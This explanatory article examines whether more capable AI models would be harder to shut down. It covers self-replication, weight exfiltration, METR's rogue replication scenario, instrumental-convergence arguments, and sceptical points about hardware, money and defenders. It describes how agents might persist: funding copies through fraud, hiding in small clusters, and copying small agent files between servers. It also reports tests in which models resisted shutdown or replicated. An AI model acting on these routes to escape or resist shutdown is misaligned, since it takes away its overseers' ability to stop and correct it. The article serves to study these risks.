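# Whether more capable AI models would be harder to shut down and contain

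## What it would mean for an AI system to persist

In the study of AI risk, persistence means that an AI system keeps operating after the people responsible for it want it stopped. It is part of a wider subject, loss of control, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Some researchers expect that as models become more capable, they will get better at staying in operation, copying themselves and avoiding removal. Sceptics answer that a model depends on scarce hardware and on money, and that the people trying to remove it will have better tools too. The dispute is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the phrase "harder to shut down" for different claims.

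### What keeps a model running

A large language model, the kind of AI discussed here, is essentially a file of learned numbers called weights. The file does nothing until a computer loads it, and it must be present wherever the model runs. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, estimates that a model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte. Models of that size usually run in data centres, on specialised chips that use a lot of electricity.

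To do more than answer questions, the model needs an agent harness, which is software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep notes. A model working through a harness is an agent. One widely used harness, OpenClaw, stores an agent's memory in a few editable text files. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, these files cover the user, the agent's identity, its rules of behaviour and the tools it can use. OpenClaw is free, but the model's host may charge for each piece of text the model reads or writes.

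Keeping an agent running costs money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's running costs as the sum of model use, outside tools, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue at least equals that sum. Otherwise, it runs only as long as a sponsor covers the difference.

Ordinary shutdown means taking away something the system needs to run. An operator ends the program, a cloud company closes the account, or a provider revokes the credentials that give the agent access to a model. Qu and colleagues call termination "trivial" for an agent that relies on one sponsor. Earning money doesn't protect an agent that runs on a single rented machine, because the host can still switch that machine off. Removal is harder than shutdown, because someone can restart the system if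 a copy of the weights and the harness survives.

### Persisting, copying and avoiding removal

An AI system self-replicates when it sets up a working copy of itself, or of another model, on a new machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring a complete copy of the weights, application code and software environment. Avoiding removal means acting against countermeasures, which are the steps people take to prevent, detect or remove an unauthorised AI system, such as patching security holes, monitoring and shutting machines down.

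*Personality self-replicators* contains a harmless example that helps to distinguish persistence from replication and from resistance to shutdown. Alice sets up an agent called BobClaw and tells it to copy itself onto a rented server, which it does. BobClaw has replicated, but neither agent has persisted, because Alice wanted both and can close both accounts. Now suppose that Alice never asks for a copy, and that when she tries to stop BobClaw, she stops another program by mistake. BobClaw persists without having copied itself or resisted shutdown. Or suppose that BobClaw interferes with her stop command, and she has the server unplugged. BobClaw tried to avoid removal but failed to persist.

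Copying itself helps an AI system persist mainly because defenders then have to find every copy. Ordinary malware shows how hard that can be. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year.

Test designers now score these abilities separately. *SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) grades models on one scale for replication and another for persistence. RepliBench, which Black, Stickland and colleagues published with the UK AI Security Institute in April 2025, divides the problem into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out of the developer's systems, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. A component test evaluates one of these steps alone. An end-to-end test is harder because the model must complete every step in one run, and an error at any step can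 end the attempt.

### Four kinds of system that might persist

Who can stop a system depends on where its weights are and who controls the machines.

AI companies use agents on their own computers to write code and do research, and one of these agents might keep running unnoticed. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, covers agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Such agents inside a developer would not need to move a terabyte of model weights, because the company already stores the weights and provides the chips and electricity to run them. But the company can also switch everything off, so they would last only while nobody notices them or while staff cannot tell which processes belong to the agents.

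A developer's off switch does not work on a stolen or leaked copy of its model. A thief or an employee might take the weights, or the model might copy them to an outside server itself, which researchers call exfiltration. Whoever runs the copy must find and pay for suitable hardware, and the power to stop it passes to hosting companies, the police and the owners of the machines.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without having to steal its weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading internationally and irreversibly after release, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. In June 2026, after the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, the company suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. One day after the government's restriction, as *Top Agentic Performance,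 Low Cost* recounts, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights. No company can withdraw those weights in the same way, but each running copy of the model is on a machine whose owner can turn it off.

The remaining kind of replicator does not copy the model's weights. An OpenClaw agent's distinctive files total about 50 kilobytes, about one twenty-millionth the size of the terabyte model above, and the agent sends its requests to a model that a provider runs for paying customers. To replicate, it only needs to copy those files to another server and start the free harness there. But the agent depends on other companies to keep running. *Personality self-replicators* lists four ways to shut it down: hosts can close its server, model providers can refuse its requests, payment companies can cut off its funds, and defenders can use security flaws in the harness. People have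 to notice the agent first, however, and a small program making requests to a language model does not stand out. The post says shutdown could be anywhere from simple to very difficult, with the most difficult cases being agents that use an open-weight model on a network no single company controls. It also predicts that this kind of replicator will arrive sooner than one that copies its weights, and will do less harm.

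### The 2023 report that named the ability

Much of the later testing goes back to a report from 2023. In it Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for the cluster of abilities needed to gain resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles without human help. They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

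- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The team deliberately left escape from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative if someone stole or leaked the weights, in which case the model would not need to break out. Uuk and colleagues, however, count exfiltration as one of the two parts of autonomous replication, so a model could meet the 2023 definition without meeting the later one.

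Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The easier tasks included finding a password in a file system and listing the day's most-read BBC stories. In harder tasks, agents had to set up a small open-weight model on a rented server or make sure that their own harness would restart if the machine did. The hardest tasks were retraining a model to handle longer texts and carrying out a phishing attack, which involves tricking a person, in this case a consenting volunteer, into giving up a password. Human graders marked each of the 48 runs as complete, partly complete or not complete.

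The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often wrote sensible plans and carried out many individual steps, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In the phishing run, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the target, made an unconvincing fake login page, and got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting. In the restart task, which tests persistence on a small scale without any copying, the Claude agent guessed wrongly where its harness was. It then tested its work with a command that would have shut the agent itself down if the real harness had been on that machine.

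The team had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, so failure was good evidence that these agents were far from it, though success would have been much weaker evidence that they were capable of it. They warned that the result might not hold for the next generation of models. The released GPT-4 had already completed three more tasks than a pre-release version, after training unrelated to replication. The scores are now out of date, since agents in a Palisade Research experiment three years later, covered in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, copied their own weights onto vulnerable machines and started working replicas there.

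A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recalled that ARA began mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and complained that people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. The 2023 report gives some support to both views. Its measurements were meant to guide security and monitoring, but the report also discussed what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time. METR has since developed a threat model of "rogue replication".

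### Ability, inclination and opportunity

A model's capability is what it can do if it tries, and its propensity is how likely it is to try in given circumstances. The 2023 tests measured only capability. To keep propensity from affecting the results, a human overseer rewrote refusals made on ethical grounds, which would otherwise have stopped the run. The phishing run needed ten such interventions, about 6% of the agent's actions.

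METR adds opportunity to means and motive, following a scheme used in criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place. METR judged that agents inside the four companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

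Evidence about one of the three is weak evidence about the others. If a model in a staged scenario tries to prevent its own replacement, the experimenters learn something about its propensity in that scenario, but very little about whether it could keep running while a competent security team tried to shut it down. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and found none with high external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in the real conditions it is meant to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also judges the evidence insufficient to determine how today's capabilities and propensities would scale to loss of control.

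### Two claims about defence

A model's opportunity to persist depends on the defenders as much as on the model, so "more capable models will be harder to remove" can mean two things. The fixed-defence claim is that more capable models persist longer and replicate more often if countermeasures stay the same. The moving-defence claim is that they persist longer even if defenders also improve, including by using AI.

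A condition from Qu and colleagues makes the difference easy to see. A line of copies survives, in their account, when new copies start faster than defenders take old ones down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

In an invented example, each running copy of an older model starts 0.5 new copies a week, and defenders remove copies at a rate of 1 per copy per week, so the average copy lasts a week. Each copy of a newer model starts 0.8 new copies a week and is better at avoiding removal, so the same defenders' removal rate falls to 0.9. The newer model's copies therefore last longer, about 1.1 weeks, and replicate more often, as the fixed-defence claim predicts. But suppose the defenders also have newer models by then, and these raise the removal rate to 1.5. The average copy of the newer model then lasts under five days, less than the older model's copies lasted against the earlier defences, so the moving-defence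 claim is false in this example.

In all three situations, takedowns outpace new copies and the population dies out, so a model can be harder to remove than the one before it and still be removable. Real takedowns also happen less evenly than a steady rate suggests, since a provider that learns to recognise one agent's requests may be able to block every copy on the same day.

Even the fixed-defence claim could be false. A more capable model may need more expensive hardware, which makes each copy harder to fund, or its training may have made it less likely to resist. The moving-defence claim also depends on how quickly defenders get good tools and use them. Uuk and colleagues note that whether safety measures are sufficient depends on how capable the constrained system is, and that researchers dispute whether any measures could be sufficient for highly capable systems.

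## The case that more capable models would be harder to remove

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, November 2024) gives the most detailed version of the case, a scenario in which no person or company can still shut down the whole system. It requires agents that are competent at a long series of tasks. Other arguments offer reasons why more capable models would have that competence, why they would use it to keep running, and why some copies might survive attempts to remove them without having planned to.

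### METR's rogue replication scenario

The scenario begins when a developer releases a model's weights or someone steals them. Agents then run on those weights with no human in charge and have to support themselves.

METR estimated what AI agents could earn from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Enough money exists, but agents might not be able to get it, because they would have to compete with established criminals and banks would react to a jump in fraud.

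The agents then turn the money into computing power. They are not legal persons, which could make it hard to buy chips, but METR thought basic identity checks probably would not stop them. They could also use consumer gaming cards, which METR estimated made up about 10% of the computing power then used to run AI models.

The number of copies this would support depends on prices and the size of the model. For example, if the agents spent $200 million a year renting data-centre chips at $2 an hour each, they could run about 11,400 chips day and night. If each copy of the weights needs eight chips, about 1,400 copies could run at once. Each copy can handle many tasks in parallel, so there could be many more working agents than copies.

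Authorities would then have to find the machines. METR assumed that the agents would spread across many small, hidden clusters instead of one large site. After speaking to experts, it concluded that agents that used known anonymity tools competently could probably hide most of the clusters. A raid on one cluster would then leave the others running.

METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. This doesn't show that replication is likely to succeed, because a plan can be unlikely to work even if no single step is impossible, and METR later chose not to prioritise a replication threshold in its own work. Agents about as capable as people might be very hard to eliminate completely, even if they held only a small part of the world's chips and posed little danger of a takeover.

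### Whether general skill carries over

Capability enters METR's scenario through the word "competent". The simplest argument that newer models will meet that condition is about transfer:

- Staying in operation consists mostly of ordinary tasks, such as writing code, running servers, finding security flaws and earning money.
- Developers train each new model to do such tasks better.
- So each new model will be better at staying in operation, even if nobody trains it to do that.

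Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that a system that writes better code might also write the code to replicate itself. GPT-4's improvement after unrelated training, in the 2023 tests, gave this some early support. By October 2026, agents had also done some of what escape would require outside tests. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that agents had broken into other people's systems and out of a developer's containment, but that full escape remained hypothetical, though "perhaps nearby".

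The premise about ordinary tasks is the weak point. Some of what an agent needs depends more on other people's decisions than on its technical skill. A host has to keep accepting its payments, and customers have to keep buying whatever it sells. A model that programs twice as well will not necessarily keep an account open twice as long. Defenders can also use the same general skills. Transfer therefore makes the fixed-defence claim likely for the technical steps, but it does not show how much longer a copy would last after those steps.

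### The arithmetic of chained steps

Small gains in general skill could still produce a large change in the whole process. If an agent must complete n steps in a row, and completes each one with probability p independently of the others, it completes the whole chain with probability

P = pⁿ

The table below gives the results for eight steps. The last column gives the results if the agent notices when a step fails and can retry it once, with the same chance of success.

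| Reliability of each step | Whole chain, no retries | Whole chain, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 72% |
| 95% | 66% | 98% |
| 99% | 92% | over 99% |

A model that improves from 80% to 95% reliability on each step looks only somewhat better in component tests, but its success rate in an eight-step end-to-end test almost quadruples. A small percentage increase in per-step reliability raises end-to-end success by about that percentage multiplied by the number of steps, so the effect is stronger in longer chains. People who hold this view therefore expect a long period in which agents nearly always fail, followed by a fast rise in success. For the same reason, a record of failed end-to-end attempts is weak evidence that success is far away, unless the testers also know how reliable the agent is at each step.

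The estimated chance of success depends more on retries than on any other assumption. An agent that succeeds at 80% of steps and can repair one failure at each step does better than an agent that succeeds at 95% but cannot repair failures. The agents of 2023 were poor at noticing and repairing their errors, so an improvement in that skill could matter more than improvements in all the others. Restarting the whole chain also helps. If a chain works 17% of the time, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 84% of the time.

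Those numbers assume that failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt carries a 30% chance that defenders notice and end the campaign. The agent's chance of ever succeeding is then

q / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

where q is the chance that one attempt works and d is the chance of discovery after a failure. With q at 17% and d at 30%, the result is about 40%, however patient the agent is. At 95% reliability per step, q is 66% and the chance of eventual success rises to 87%. More capable agents gain twice here, because they succeed more often and give defenders fewer failures to notice.

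Failures may also share a cause. In an extreme case, 80% of target systems are so poorly defended that every step works, and the other 20% are so well defended that none does. Each step still succeeds 80% of the time on average, but the whole chain also succeeds 80% of the time, rather than the 17% expected if steps failed independently. Retrying doesn't help against the well-defended systems, because the same defence stops the agent every time. Even thousands of runs on easy systems wouldn't show how often the agent would succeed on well-defended ones.

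Once an agent is running, its risk of being discovered or breaking down compounds for as long as it tries to persist. A copy with a 95% chance of getting through each week undiscovered and in working order has a 66% chance of lasting eight weeks, but only a 7% chance of lasting a year. To persist for long, a population of copies has to replace its losses or become extremely reliable.

### Staying on as a means to other ends

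Being able to complete the chain does not give an agent a reason to start it. The usual argument that it would have one is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find the same intermediate goals useful. Applied to persistence, it runs like this:

- An agent is more likely to achieve almost any future goal if it is still running.
- A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise this.
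- So more intelligent agents are more likely to try to stay in operation, almost whatever their goals are.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form. It applies to any agent with a goal that extends into the future and that its own later actions would help bring about, even if the agent places no value on its own survival. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the research group Palisade, gives a similar explanation for why current models resist shutdown in tests. According to the summary of his interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, he attributes this resistance to a strong drive to complete tasks rather than a survival drive as such. If he is right, a model that has finished its task has no reason to keep running, and the concern is mainly about tasks with no clear end.

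Bostrom also made an exception that matters for software. An agent that can copy itself exactly need not care much about any one copy, since another with the same goals will do the work. It might let an operator shut down one copy without resisting, but it would have a reason to make sure another existed and to prevent anyone from changing its goals.

The weakest step in the argument is from recognising that survival is useful to trying to survive. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent that values obeying its operators, or dislikes the harm that resistance would cause, could understand that staying on would be useful and still let them shut it down.

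Some researchers have tried to close the gap mathematically by counting goals. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down now or stay on and later settle in one of nine other states. If its goals are random, each of the ten final states is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it prefers to stay on nine times out of ten.

A theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021 makes this much more general. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as

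Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward the agent can collect from s if it acts as well as possible, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second under most ways of swapping rewards between states. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so it has very few futures, and the best policy avoids it for most reward functions.

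Thorstad has two objections that bear directly on shutdown. One is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the values it would have if someone shuffled them. He describes an agent that values the shutdown state at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. It will shut itself down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would have kept it running. The theorem helps predict what a trained model will do only if training picks goals roughly at random, which the theorem does not show.

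His other objection is that counting states gives strange answers. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. In the example above, 90 out of every 99 agents with random goals, about 91%, would choose a Dreamland with 90 states. Either designers have an easy solution to the problem, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is weak evidence of what the agent prefers.

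In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and calculates that an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires has no better than even odds of making the choices that promote its survival. He does find biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. But an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources. Critics reply that none of his models includes an action like the ones people worry about, such as disabling an off switch, so his result may have little bearing on them. The bias towards having more choices later will also favour staying on in many real situations, because an agent that is off has no choices.

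*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the most useful result for predicting behaviour. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He proves that if one option allows everything another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But he also proves that no ranking by power can cover every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. The ranking often can't compare resisting shutdown with accepting it, because an agent that resists gains running time but may lose its operators' trust and access to their tools, so neither option includes everything the other offers.

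Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would be attractive under almost any goal. It may predict very little when the agent has many rivals and seeking power is risky and takes a lot of resources. An agent running on a company's servers today is in the second situation, so instrumental convergence is a reason to test whether models resist shutdown, but only a weak reason to expect that any particular model will. It would be a stronger reason if agents became capable enough that resistance usually worked.

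### Adapting when defenders respond

Defenders will learn from each encounter with an agent that does try to stay in operation. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, and it stops spreading when defenders close the security holes it relies on. A reasoning system could look for another way to spread. The argument is that removal works largely by making a known method fail, so each round of removal will achieve less against a system that can replace the failed method.

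Palisade's self-replication experiment gives this argument limited support. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that models had to find a network's vulnerabilities themselves, and that in some runs the original agent created a second agent to do the copying. A fixed program could not have reorganised the work like that. But the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities, and nobody was closing them while the models worked. The experiment tested whether agents could find a route, while the argument depends on their finding a new one after losing the first.

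The comparison with malware also leaves out the people who write the malware. Criminals rewrite their programs when defenders catch up, so malware can recover without being able to reason, as Emotet did after the police action of 2021. An AI system could adapt faster, because each copy could revise its own approach immediately without waiting for an author. It could also keep going after the police had arrested everyone involved.

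On the other hand, copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If defenders find a reliable way to recognise or mislead that model, they may be able to use it against every copy. A criminal group with several programmers might be more varied than a thousand identical agents. The argument is therefore strongest for agents that can switch between models or differ in some other way.

### Selection among copies

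Differences between copies are the starting point of another argument, which does not require any agent to plan for survival. It borrows its premises from evolutionary biology:

- Copies of an agent differ from one another.
- Some of the differences affect how long a copy lasts or how often it replicates.
- New copies inherit them.
- So the population will come to consist of the kinds of copy that last and spread.

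Selection can work quickly. If 99% of the copies in a population only replace themselves each week, while 1% have some difference that lets them increase by 20% a week, the faster-growing kind will make up more than half of the population after half a year. The difference could be a better method or a greater tendency to make copies. Selection could therefore produce agents inclined to replicate even if the developer had trained the original model not to.

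But this selection works only if the population lasts long enough. Suppose defenders are more effective, so that the number of ordinary copies falls by 50% a week and the number of more durable copies by 40%. The durable copies have the same relative advantage as before, but starting from 10,000 copies, only about ten remain after ten weeks, and probably fewer than one in ten of those is durable. If this argument is right, early removal matters a great deal, because defenders who act late may face a population that their own earlier efforts have made more durable.

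The premises about variation are open to doubt. Computers copy files exactly, so a thousand copies of one set of weights are identical unless something changes them. Any changes may not be useful, since a random change to a program usually breaks it. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze point to computer viruses as an apparent counterexample to the common assumption that whatever replicates can also evolve. Selection among AI agents would have to work on parts that can change without breaking the agent, such as its notes, instructions or choice of model.

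The argument from selection also depends less on capability than the other arguments do. Selection can favour the most durable agents a given model can support, but it cannot take them far beyond what that model can do. A more capable model would raise that limit. It might also make better changes on purpose, which would make the process look more like engineering than evolution.

### Agents made of a few text files

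The selection argument best fits agents that consist of a few text files and send their requests to a model running elsewhere. People sometimes call these agents personality self-replicators. Changing a sentence in an agent's instructions seldom stops it from working, and agents can combine files from several sources, so useful changes could build up in a way that they do not in viruses.

These agents would also avoid one of the main practical obstacles to replication, which is moving a very large file unnoticed. Current models can copy the text files and start the harness. Paying for the server and the model is harder, but some hosting is free and agents have begun to earn small amounts. People may also help, either because an agent persuades or pays them or because they like the idea of software that lives independently.

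When a provider offers a better model, every agent that uses it becomes more capable at once, without copying anything or finding better hardware. An agent whose provider blocks it can move to another, and it will have more alternatives as more models become good enough to run an agent for long periods. How hard this kind of replicator is to remove therefore depends on how many capable models are available, not only on how good the best one is.

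Nobody has shown that such agents can keep themselves going. Copying the files once is easy, but the agent then has to pay its bills, repair its own mistakes and avoid attention for months. There is little good evidence on how reliably such agents manage long tasks. Advocates of the argument think the harm would probably resemble that of computer viruses, which waste money and time every year without threatening civilisation.

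### The claim that shutdown may soon be impossible

Ladish has drawn the strongest conclusion from evidence of this kind. Landymore quotes his warning to The Guardian that soon "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He thinks such a system could take its own weights and spread copies over thousands of machines. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, describes a less conspicuous route in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). An AI system could arrange to run on outside hardware, either by paying for it or by using it without the paying customer's knowledge, and its developer could not then stop it by unplugging its own machines.

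Others in the field share the concern but are less certain. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents able to take over the internet might be six to 12 months away. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports more cautiously that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. It also notes that the strongest systems already run across many machines, so even their owners cannot shut them down by switching off a single machine.

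Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, thinks the experiment supports much less than Ladish thinks it does. He compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects that even a medium level of monitoring in a real company would make the results far less alarming. He also thinks that moving such large files would expose the agents. These objections concern present models and ordinary networks, while Ladish is making a forecast, so both could be right for now. But "no one" is a very strong term. In Aguirre's example, the company that owns the hardware can still switch the system off but doesn't know that it should, so the system is hard to shut down for as long as it stays hidden.

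Ladish also doubts that better defences will solve the problem. He argues that attackers can still deceive people into giving them access, even if defenders have more computing power and get the best models first. A company can't fix this weakness with a software update, but it can limit what any one employee can approve. An agent that has tricked its way onto a machine also still has to stay there after someone notices it.

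## The case that hardware, money and defenders set the limit

O'Reilly's remark about large files is part of a broader sceptical case. Sceptics can accept that newer models are better at the technical steps of replication, but they doubt that those steps decide how long a system lasts. In their view, a copy survives only while it has a suitable machine, enough income to pay for that machine, and no competent defender trying to remove it. Greater capability may do little to secure these conditions, and it can make a suitable machine harder to find.

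### The most capable models are the hardest to move

Among models released around the same time, the most capable are usually the largest. The table below shows how long files of different sizes take to copy, and how many chips with 80 gigabytes of memory it takes to hold them. The times are for a connection that carries nothing else. The chip counts cover only the weights, and running a model takes more memory.

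| Item | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenClaw agent's text files | 50 kilobytes | under a second | under a second | none |
| Weight file in Palisade's experiment | 119 gigabytes | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 2 |
| Model with 500 billion weights | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| Hypothetical larger model | 5 terabytes | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 63 |

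O'Reilly focuses mainly on the traffic, because an intruder who sends 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in is very noticeable. Landymore quotes him comparing this to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". O'Reilly accepts that the experiment was probably the first in which an AI model broke into a server and copied itself there, but he points out that malware has been copying itself for decades.

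Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, puts more weight on the resources a copy needs. He told Live Science that it was "not currently feasible" for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. He thinks the more realistic concern for now is criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, calls Palisade's agent "a worm with a planner attached". He finds the method familiar, though he thinks the speed of improvement is new.

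These objections suggest that a model small enough to run on many machines may lack the skill to keep itself running, while a model with that skill may be too large for most machines. *Algorithmic perfection*, a discussion on LessWrong, says rogue replication requires a model to succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 40 hours or more. On its optimistic view, the necessary skills come only with size, and a model with 70 billion weights would be very far from meeting that requirement. The corresponding fear is that someone will train a model of 7 to 70 billion weights to replicate, and that it will spread like ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000.

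The table also supports part of the reply. The file in Palisade's experiment takes about 15 minutes to copy over a fast connection. The transfer would stand out on a well-monitored office network, but many networks have little monitoring, and data centres routinely move files that large. An agent made of text files doesn't need such a large transfer, but the company that provides its model can cut it off.

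The trade-off also applies only between models from the same period. Developers keep fitting a given level of skill into fewer weights, so a portable model may later match one that once needed a data centre. Anthropic has examined this possibility in an experiment on cheap devices. Size therefore probably delays the spread of a dangerous skill without preventing it. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the larger models have found.

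### Competing for income and computing power

A rogue copy also has to earn enough money to support itself. The economic objection is that its income depends on how good it is compared with legitimate AI, so a general improvement in AI does not make it richer. A copy of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have been extremely valuable in 2011, when no other program could write a passable page. Anyone trying to make a living from its writing now would be competing with much better models that cost very little to use.

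Legitimate companies have lower costs as well as better models. The copy in the earlier example, which needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, costs $384 a day to run whether or not it has any work. Suppose a large provider pays the same for its chips but has enough customers to keep them busy 60% of the time, while the rogue copy finds work only 10% of the time. An hour of useful work then costs the provider about $27 and the rogue copy $160. If the rogue copy has to charge the same $27 to compete, it takes in about $64 a day and loses $320.

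This example favors the rogue copy because it assumes that the two models are equally good and that the provider gets no discount. A stolen copy of the best model might start with an advantage, but it would lose it when developers released a better model, unless it could also improve itself. Better-funded buyers can also outbid it for chips, and renting enough chips to compete on scale makes it easier to notice.

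The best reply is that a rogue agent can survive without making a profit. A company will leave a business that earns none, but an agent with no owner to pay can carry on as long as it covers its costs, and falling prices cut those costs as well as its income. The agent could also avoid the legitimate market. One modest fraud each week could cover a copy that costs $384 a day, and a copy would pay nothing for chips on a machine it had broken into.

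However, a rogue agent would face competition in crime too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes human attackers who use cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. They can commit the same frauds as a rogue agent, and they have bank accounts and accomplices. If the agent steals computing power, the owner may notice that a machine has slowed down or that the electricity bill has risen.

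The economic objection is therefore much stronger against a large population of rogue agents than against a small one. It is hard to see how such agents could outgrow the legitimate economy, but the objection doesn't rule out a few thousand of them surviving on fraud and neglected hardware, much as human criminals do.

### What capable models do for defenders

The same skill that helps an agent find a way into a computer helps the computer's owner close it. Owners have some advantages, since they can read their own source code and any fix they publish protects everyone who installs it.

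*When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of a trial in nine public bodies, gives an idea of the cost of finding weaknesses in code with AI. Staff used AI models to search the bodies' code, and in a month they recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. The models could follow a weakness from one service into another, which ordinary scanners cannot do. Staff already knew about some of the problems and had protected against them, but others were new and critical. The bodies fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

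An attacker could buy a similar search at a similar price, though usually without the source code. How quickly the owner can act on the results is more important. The £13,000 does not include the staff time needed to check and repair the weaknesses, and an organisation gains little from finding hundreds of problems if it fixes few of them.

#### Proofs that leave nothing to find

Defenders can use a model to find and fix flaws, but a more capable attacker may find one that the model missed. A mathematical proof can rule out one kind of flaw. If a program is proven not to crash in a certain way, no attacker can make it crash that way under the conditions the proof covers, however capable the attacker's model is.

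In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company and its partner Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. Such proofs used to take experts years. A computer can check each proof step by step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

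According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry points (the places where test programs feed data into a library), or about two per library. They hold for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most servers use other chips. A proof that a program will not crash also does not protect against a stolen password or an employee who approves the wrong request.

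Anthropic presents the work as a response to a worsening problem, writing that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs and that the standard defences are no longer sufficient. The proofs are good evidence that capable models can give defenders a lasting advantage, but so far only in small areas of software. They count against any version of the moving-defence claim that assumes attackers will always find another vulnerability.

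#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites, provides a real-world test. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how to exploit them and told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The pair of flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

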